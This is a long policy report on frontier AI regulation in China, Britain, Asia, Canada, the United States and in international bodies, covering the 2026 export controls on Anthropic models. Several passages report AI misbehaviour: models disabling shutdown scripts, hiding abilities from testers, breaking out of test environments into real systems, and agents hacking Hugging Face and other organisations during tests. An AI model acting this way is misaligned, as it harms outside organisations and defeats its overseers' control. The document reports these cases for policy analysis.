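The CAC often publishes a demanding draft and then softens it. Its December 2025 draft on human-like services would have required a person to take over any conversation in which a user proposed suicide, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact (PocketGamer.biz's *China tightens rules on emerging gen AI tech*). The final version relaxed several requirements but became stricter about children, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. Children under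 14 need a parent's consent, and companies may not offer virtual partners to minors.

### How a chatbot gets approved

The CAC had softened its rules on generative AI in the same way. It published a draft in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final text in July.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models not offered to the public | Not clearly excluded | Excluded |
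| Training data | Provider guarantees that it is true and accurate | Provider takes effective steps to improve its accuracy |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Prohibited output | Provider retrains the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Provider corrects the problem, with no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
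| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000 | Penalties under existing laws |

The draft set requirements no developer could meet, since a language model trained on much of the internet will sometimes produce false statements. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but seven authorities, including the economic planning agency and the science ministry, issued the final text. Their involvement probably helps explain the changes, because these bodies wanted Chinese companies to catch up with OpenAI. The final text kept the political requirements that content reflect "core socialist values" and not encourage people to overthrow the state.

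A company in China can let its own staff use a chatbot it has built without approval. Before opening the chatbot to the public, it must assess the training data and the chatbot's answers. It must then send the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), along with its user agreement, list of blocked keywords and test questions.

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets the pass marks. 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that at least 96 percent of the training material must count as safe. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions meant to draw out prohibited content. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped write these requirements. A firm cannot pass simply by having its chatbot avoid politics, because the standard's February 2024 predecessor also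 tested chatbots on acceptable questions about subjects such as China's political system and history, and allowed them to refuse no more than 5 percent.

The provincial office runs its own checks and passes the application to Beijing. If the CAC accepts it, the service goes on a public list and the firm displays its filing number. The firm cannot launch until officials agree, so the procedure works much like a licence, although it is called a filing. The firm must also file its algorithm within ten working days of launch. A company that builds an app on an approved model usually goes through a shorter local registration. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services.

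### Does China regulate frontier risk?

China's approval procedure lets the state examine a model before release, as the 2023 white paper on frontier AI recommended for Western governments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats the procedure as a foundation for dealing with AI emergencies, but acknowledges that Chinese rules primarily target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. The February 2024 standard advised providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon, but it included no test for any of these.

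The procedure also applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China. It does not clearly cover publishing a model's weights, which is how most leading Chinese models reach the rest of the world.

The government's interest in more extreme risks is clearer in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, writes under the CAC's guidance. The first version, from September 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Version 2.0 also warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this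 a significant development but was unsatisfied with the proposed remedy, which was to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from open models.

The framework has no legal force, but China amended a binding law, the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from January 2026. In a new article on AI, the state promises to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the article introduced no new legal requirements.

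In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed commitments to set up safety teams, test their own models by attacking them, and disclose more about them. Unlike the companies that signed in Seoul, they did not promise to set thresholds at which they would stop. Leading Chinese institutions then launched the China AI Safety & Development Association at the Paris summit as a counterpart to foreign testing institutes (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025)).

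Developers could ignore every warning in Framework 2.0 without breaking the law. An industry ministry think tank that helps write standards and run evaluations also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

But the documents have become more specific, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping himself warned that AI should always remain under human control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published that September, describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The last example closely matches the attack on Hugging Face. The preface also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. The framework has political uses too, since it lists foreign export controls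 among AI's "inherent" safety risks.

AI agents are the most likely subject of a binding rule. In May 2026 the CAC and two ministries issued guidelines under which developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users have the final say over an agent's decisions. According to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026), Chinese authorities had also approved a project to write a compulsory national standard. In The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, said the national standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

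On 3 November a senior planning official, Wang Ruomeng, said that the government was speeding up legislation to supervise AI throughout a model's life, and that developers should disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities (Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*). These rules would be the closest Chinese equivalent to the duties in Europe and California, but they were still only planned. Chinese officials pay attention to loss of control but have not yet required any developer to test for it.

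### A Chinese definition of the frontier model

The first Chinese rule that singles out frontier models appeared in October 2026 as a draft export control. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to transfer a large model's weights, source code or training methods abroad if the model met any one of three tests:

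- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The compute test would have covered no Chinese model released as of 20 October, since the largest training run had used about 2 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimates. The parameter test would have covered four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Like DeepSeek-V3, many large Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design and need little training compute for their size, so total parameter count is the more useful test for them. A developer could still avoid the parameter test by building a model just under the limit. The ranking test is much vaguer, because the draft names no ranking body and a weak model could qualify by being popular.

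Other clauses would restrict exports based on a model's training data. A company could not export a model trained on what the state classes as "core data", and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data", unless such data made up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and the model met further conditions (Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026)).

The Commerce Ministry said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The draft does little to keep AI under human control, since a developer could train a dangerous model and offer it to customers in China without a licence. It would do more to keep valuable technology in the country. One clause covers the sale of a Chinese company to a foreign owner, as when Meta agreed to buy the AI agent company Manus in December 2025 and Chinese officials had the deal reversed.

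The ministry does not seem to want to end open release. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the controls would exclude technology already in the public domain, and that exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. The list was still a draft on 17 November, but since 16 October companies have had to register many transfers of the listed technologies with the ministry beforehand.

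### Britain's promised bill

The British government has more expertise in testing frontier models than almost any other government, but Britain has no law on them. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's programme, repeated the plan in weaker terms, but no bill followed.

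The British government appears to have delayed the bill mainly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed it for this reason and because they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June they were talking about a broader bill that would also cover copyright, after a long dispute in Parliament over whether developers could train models on creative work without permission. Combining the subjects made the bill harder to write, because rules to prevent a catastrophe had to wait for an agreement between musicians and technology companies.

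Developers voluntarily give the AI Security Institute access to their models, which also makes it easier for ministers to delay legislation, because they can learn about the models without it. Still, Britain has a stronger reason to legislate than most countries without a frontier AI law, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a British court could easily enforce a legal duty on it.

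On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator to deal with severe risks to human rights. Existing regulators, such as the data protection authority, apply their own laws to AI, and none is responsible for frontier models. The committee's proposal is much broader than Labour's original promise to regulate a few developers, and the bill would probably take longer to draft. The government's update on AI policy, published a week before the committee's call, listed no frontier bill.

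### South Korea, Japan and Canada

South Korea wanted a single law to support its AI industry and reassure the public. The National Assembly combined 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act promotes AI, including through support for research, data centres and small companies. The rest requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems. Large foreign firms must also appoint a local representative.

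The OhmyNews opinion series *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* argues that the Act is built around ten areas of use, such as healthcare, hiring and lending, and cannot deal with agents that move between them. This criticism of the high-impact rules is reasonable, but it overlooks the separate duties for developers of models above a compute threshold. These developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and monitor safety incidents.

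The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. According to OhmyNews, companies had asked the science ministry only about ten times whether a system counted as high-impact. Few systems may fall into the category, but companies also have little reason to ask while they won't be fined for a mistake.

Japan's government was worried more that too few people were using AI. In a survey for its 2024 white paper on communications, only 9 percent of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46 percent in the United States and 56 percent in China. In May 2025 the Japanese parliament passed a law to promote AI research and use. The law set up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires companies to cooperate with government policy, but it has no penalties and no special duties for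 frontier developers. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies.

Companies in Japan often follow informal guidance from ministries because they will have to deal with those ministries again. Foreign developers may have less reason to. In October 2025 the government asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright with its video generator Sora 2, which users were filling with characters from Japanese animation. OpenAI had already promised to give copyright owners more control, so it is unclear how much the request achieved. A company with a strong commercial reason to refuse such a request would face no fine under the promotion law, although Japan's copyright and criminal laws would still apply.

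Canada came closer than Britain or Japan to passing a strict law. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of a privacy bill, would have put duties on companies that built or ran high-impact systems, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue for the most serious offences. In late 2023 the government proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems. Critics objected that ministers had consulted too few people and had left the definitions of central terms, including "high-impact", to later regulations. The bill lapsed in January 2025, while still in committee, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament.

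The bill died because of a political accident, but the next government chose not to revive it. Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that the government would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and focus on the economic benefits. American pressure may have contributed. That month Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and a strict AI law would have applied to many of the same firms. For frontier models, the new government inherited a testing institute and a voluntary code from 2023, whose signatories promise to assess the risks of their generative systems before releasing them.

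## Export controls and government review of new models in the United States

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends a listed item abroad or supplies it to certain foreigners. The United States placed such controls on AI chips in October 2022. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same body of law to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. Congress had never given officials the power to stop the release of a dangerous model, so they used a law written for other purposes.

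### From chips to model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the 2022 rules to slow China's military modernisation. The rules defined a controlled chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia reduced that speed in the H800, a chip it made for China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on it. In October 2023 BIS dropped the speed test and judged chips by their computing power and "performance density", roughly computing power relative to chip size, which brought the H800 under control. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries because Chinese firms were buying chips through intermediaries.

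Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips that they were not allowed to buy. The 2023 rule barred shipments to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not mention Chinese customers using the chips over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* discussion (January 2025), the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's data centres.

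That month, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with an exception for 18 allies and a quota for most other countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that the rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The threshold was again 10^26 training operations. Controlling chips alone left a gap, because a company that obtained a copy of the weights could run the model without the chips needed to train it.

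The weights rule never had any practical effect, because in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025)). That December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip that earlier controls had kept out of China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records showing that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

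BIS addressed the renting of computing power on 16 November 2026, in an interim rule that also repealed the Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China or another arms-embargoed country more than a fixed amount of computing power. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Brazil and to the four Southeast Asian countries.

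The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). At 40 percent of their top speed, a common rate in large training runs, 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but they could repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. The rule will therefore hinder a Chinese company that wants to train a very large model abroad much more than one that has learned to train efficiently.

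### Mythos and the order of 2 June

Before April 2026, the Trump administration treated safety rules mainly as an obstacle to competing with China. Then Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners as a security precaution. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) describes the concern that such models can find unknown flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out complex operations with little human help.

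Officials responsible for government networks could recognise this danger without accepting any theory about superintelligence. They also had a reason to want the same model early, because it could help them repair those networks. A private company, Anthropic, was deciding which banks, utilities and agencies got it first, and the administration was already in a dispute with that company. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

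Some officials talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs, and the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews. The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May was much milder. Developers could volunteer a model for review up to 90 days before its release to trusted partners, and under its terms the order was not intended to create a licence. Trump cancelled the signing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied against the order overnight. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* adds that Sacks warned a voluntary review might later become compulsory. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to sign.

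Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable changes. The 90 days had become 30, though some in the industry had asked for 14, and the commerce secretary had gained a formal role in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument.

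Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer systems. For example, it sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Section 3 contains the classified test of cyber capabilities and the voluntary scheme for up to 30 days of early access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer and the government then choose together which trusted partners receive a model first, aiming to protect critical infrastructure.

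Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This clause prevents officials from reading a licensing power into the section, but it does not limit their powers under other laws, such as those on export control.

Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders thought it did almost nothing to protect people. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported it but wanted the reviews to be mandatory (Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026)). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the voluntary label a fiction. A company that stayed out would face no penalty but might be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts, according to a law firm's analysis, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model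 Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

### The letter to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An is-informed letter is a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a named item. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two were the same underlying model. Fable had safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had some of the safeguards removed and was available to a smaller group.

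Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. It could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way around Fable's safeguards that would have given users the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor flaws, which were already public and which other companies' models could also find. It accepted that nobody could yet make a model immune to such bypasses,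 and argued that a recall on these grounds would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government had given it only spoken evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. Even if the government's account was correct, the remedy did not suit the problem well. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, but the letter did not restrict Americans. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. In June the department was preventing Canadians from using a chatbot, although it had approved chips for Alibaba by May.

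On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than the public version, therefore came back first, for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while the public version remained unavailable. The department withdrew the restrictions around the beginning of July. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the length of the shutdown at nineteen days.

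By then Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, had asked a judge to cancel the directive, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. The withdrawal lets the government argue that the court has nothing left to decide.

### Whether giving access to a model is an export

The department relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both apply only if Anthropic was exporting something the law covers.

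That requires the model to be a controlled item, and the department apparently treated it as "technology" in the letter. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some product. A model's weights are information, so the Diffusion Rule had a reasonable basis for controlling them. But the letter named the models themselves, and Mayer Brown points out that it did not identify any product they were necessary for. The department could have answered that Mythos helps people produce attack software, but people have always written such software without it, so it would be hard to call Mythos "necessary". The word "models" appears in the regulations' definition of technology, but it has been there since at least 1996 and obviously did not refer to chatbots.

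The department also had to show that Anthropic was exporting the model. When a customer in Toronto types a question into Fable, the customer gets an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no software or technology is transferred. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That support would make it harder for BIS to convince a judge that it already had this power.

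The government's best reply is that some of the model's answers, such as working attack code sent to a foreign user, might themselves be controlled technology. This argument would support requiring a licence for dangerous answers, but it is a much less convincing reason to stop a foreigner from using the model to edit a spreadsheet.

Finally, the restriction had to match the grounds given for it. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that, although it accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

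The second step, remote access, looks the weakest. The November rule on rented chips has a firmer basis, because the chips are already controlled items and BIS attached a condition to how data centres use them. WilmerHale still thinks the rule appears to expand the agency's authority. BIS maintains that its 2023 wording banned such rentals from the start, a claim that could make companies liable for deals they believed were legal.

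### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it instead of the open launch the company had planned. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release.

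The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these events amount to licensing in practice. The government decided who could have GPT-5.6 and when, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank also warns that a president could use such a system to favour a company in which his family had invested, or to give one party's campaign early access to a new model.

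No company has yet refused a request, so it is unclear whether the government would punish a refusal. The letter to Anthropic followed a specific report about a bypass, and officials did not present it as a penalty for staying out of the voluntary scheme. But a developer planning a launch has to consider that a refusal might be punished. An unpublished request that a company does not dare to refuse has much the same effect as a licence, with fewer protections, since a licensing law would normally set out criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

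The administration could have removed some of this uncertainty by publishing the voluntary framework, which was due on 1 August, but it chose to keep the finished document private. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, although the framework itself is not. On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

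Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. A covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and employees would have limited access. If those employees include the developer's own staff, the framework would restrict internal use before release, which earlier American rules had hardly addressed.

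The framework excludes open models, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington. Chinese developers had little reason to volunteer anyway, so the exclusion matters more to American companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) found that some developers of open models feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Most smaller companies were not at the meeting, so they could not check whether this fear was justified.

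Secrecy makes the tests harder to game, but the government has less reason to hide the thresholds for review. De Mooy notes that the key lengths covered by encryption export rules have long been public, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. If a similar threshold were published for AI, developers would know whether to expect a review. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the White House had still not released the framework by 13 October.

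### How the summer's break-ins changed the debate

Until July, the US government had mostly worried that criminals or foreign governments would misuse a model after its release. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. In early August, Meta reported that its Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its evaluations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

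These cases all happened during tests and involved no outside criminals, so a review just before release would have done little to prevent them. The disclosures therefore shifted the debate from releasing models to controlling them inside the laboratory, and from misuse by outsiders to the developer's own responsibility.

Legislators responded with bills on these points, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy proposed letting people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack into computers. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown in certain catastrophic incidents. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial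 Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to oversee it.

The Sanders bill also shows how hard such a pause would be to define. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and enter secured systems without permission. Models in use in 2026 had arguably done both, so the bill's reach would depend on how many of its criteria a model had to meet.

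The White House response was the voluntary accord that Trump and six executives signed at the end of September.

### What the federal bills would do

The most developed proposals in Congress are less drastic. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act. It dates from June, before the Hugging Face attack, but the attack gave its supporters a better argument. OpenAI published a blueprint the same month. By early November Anthropic had privately given members of Congress a full draft bill, which Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

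| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A stronger CAISI, plus the checks in the state laws it would copy |
| Power to stop a model | The commerce secretary issues an emergency order | The Commerce Department asks a federal judge | None in the state laws it would copy |
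| State laws | Trahan's revision would displace only weaker ones | Overrides some on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Puts the main state laws into federal law, then overrides the states |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power covers internal use, it could have applied to OpenAI's agents in July. The secretary could act without waiting for a court, which would help if agents were already attacking a power grid. This is also the proposal's main danger, since Lutnick would have held this power in June 2026, when his department had just shut off a model used by the public without explaining why.

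Anthropic's draft would make a repeat of the June directive very difficult. A judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. If Anthropic's account of the bypass is accurate, the government would have lost under these rules. The draft plainly protects Anthropic, but it also matches the company's request on the day of the directive that the government be able to block models through a fair and transparent process.

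Baker Botts observes that none of the disclosed incidents caused damage on this scale. A court might still have been able to act, because the test concerns risk rather than past harm. The government would have to persuade a judge that an attack on a software platform could have led to something far worse. In November, California's advisers suggested a compromise in which an order takes effect immediately and the developer can then challenge it in court.

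OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress would copy California's, New York's and Illinois's laws and then block the states from going further. This answers the strongest objection to the 2025 moratorium, that nothing would have replaced the state rules. It would also freeze those rules as they stood in mid-2026, before California's lawsuit and its proposals for licensed auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any preemption to depend on a strong federal standard and to cover only the specific subject that Congress has regulated, such as tests for catastrophic risk.

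Other legislators want the government itself to examine models. The bill that Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the Energy Department carry out compulsory reviews. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would give NIST, the standards agency, the lead in testing and verifying models.

### The November elections

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, the party will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. Democrats also won six more governorships, for a total of 30, so new state laws may come faster than federal ones.

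In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, and data centres may have mattered more to voters. Voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which use a lot of power and can be seen from people's homes. The poll is good evidence that AI had become an election issue, but weak evidence that the public supported any particular rule on frontier models.

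The new majority cannot legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which requires about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Bipartisan support for the FRONTIER Act is therefore valuable, but it was weakening by the end of November. Trahan was rewriting the bill to protect stricter state laws and require audits of recursive self-improvement, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats also disagreed about whether to create a special committee on AI, because the chairs of existing committees did not want to give up their authority.

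Chip controls had better prospects. Pressure for them grew in November, after reports that American officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, of working for Chinese intelligence. Legislators were trying to add several chip bills to the annual defence act before the Congress ended. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported including chip restrictions in the defence act, which Congress had not passed as of 1 December. Any frontier model bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

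## International agreements and bodies

Outside the European Union, no international agreement obliges companies that build frontier models to do anything. Governments have signed one treaty and several voluntary codes and appeals, and have set up forums for discussion. The table starts with the most binding of these.

| Agreement or body | Who takes on a duty or makes a promise | What they undertake | Legal force |
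|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding once five have ratified |
| Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | Developers that choose to follow it | Test for risks, secure models and publish their limits | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Six governments and ten companies | Allow outside tests, share warnings and be able to stop models | None |
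| US-China incident channel, 2026 | The two governments | Alert each other to serious AI incidents | No published rules |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, 2026 | Leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission | Support testing, common standards and a possible new institution | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Nobody | Summarise evidence and discuss policy | None |

### A treaty on human rights

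The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. By 11 February 2025 it had 13 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union (Government of Canada, *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and as of March 2026 none had ratified it.

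States that ratify must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a city used an AI system to refuse someone housing benefit, for example, that person should be able to get enough information to challenge the decision and complain to an authority.

These duties apply fully to public bodies and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures", so a state could ratify the treaty and require very little of its AI developers. Negotiators agreed to give states this choice after the United States and some other countries resisted covering the private sector.

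The treaty contains almost nothing specific to frontier models because it addresses AI's effects on people's rights rather than models' capabilities. It has no compute threshold and no test for dangerous capabilities. It also exempts national defence, activities that protect national security, and most research on systems not yet available for use. The research exemption does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights. A lawyer might argue that it therefore does not cover the test during which agents broke into Hugging Face, but even then the duty to act would belong to a government, not to OpenAI.

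The American signature dates from the Biden administration. Donald Trump opposes international regulation of AI, so ratification is unlikely while he is president.

### Voluntary codes for companies

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his executive order, they agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. It lists eleven actions, such as testing whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, protecting model weights, publishing each system's limits and marking AI-generated content. Seven companies had made similar promises to the White House in July. The G7 asked developers everywhere to follow the code, but left each government to decide how to apply it.

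In February 2025 the OECD introduced a standard questionnaire about how companies apply the code, and it publishes their answers. The first twenty reports appeared that April, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese firms. Because every company answers the same questions, the reports are easier to compare than the companies' safety frameworks. But companies face no penalty for not responding, and the OECD does not check the answers, so readers cannot tell from a report whether a firm's tests for biological risks, for example, are any good.

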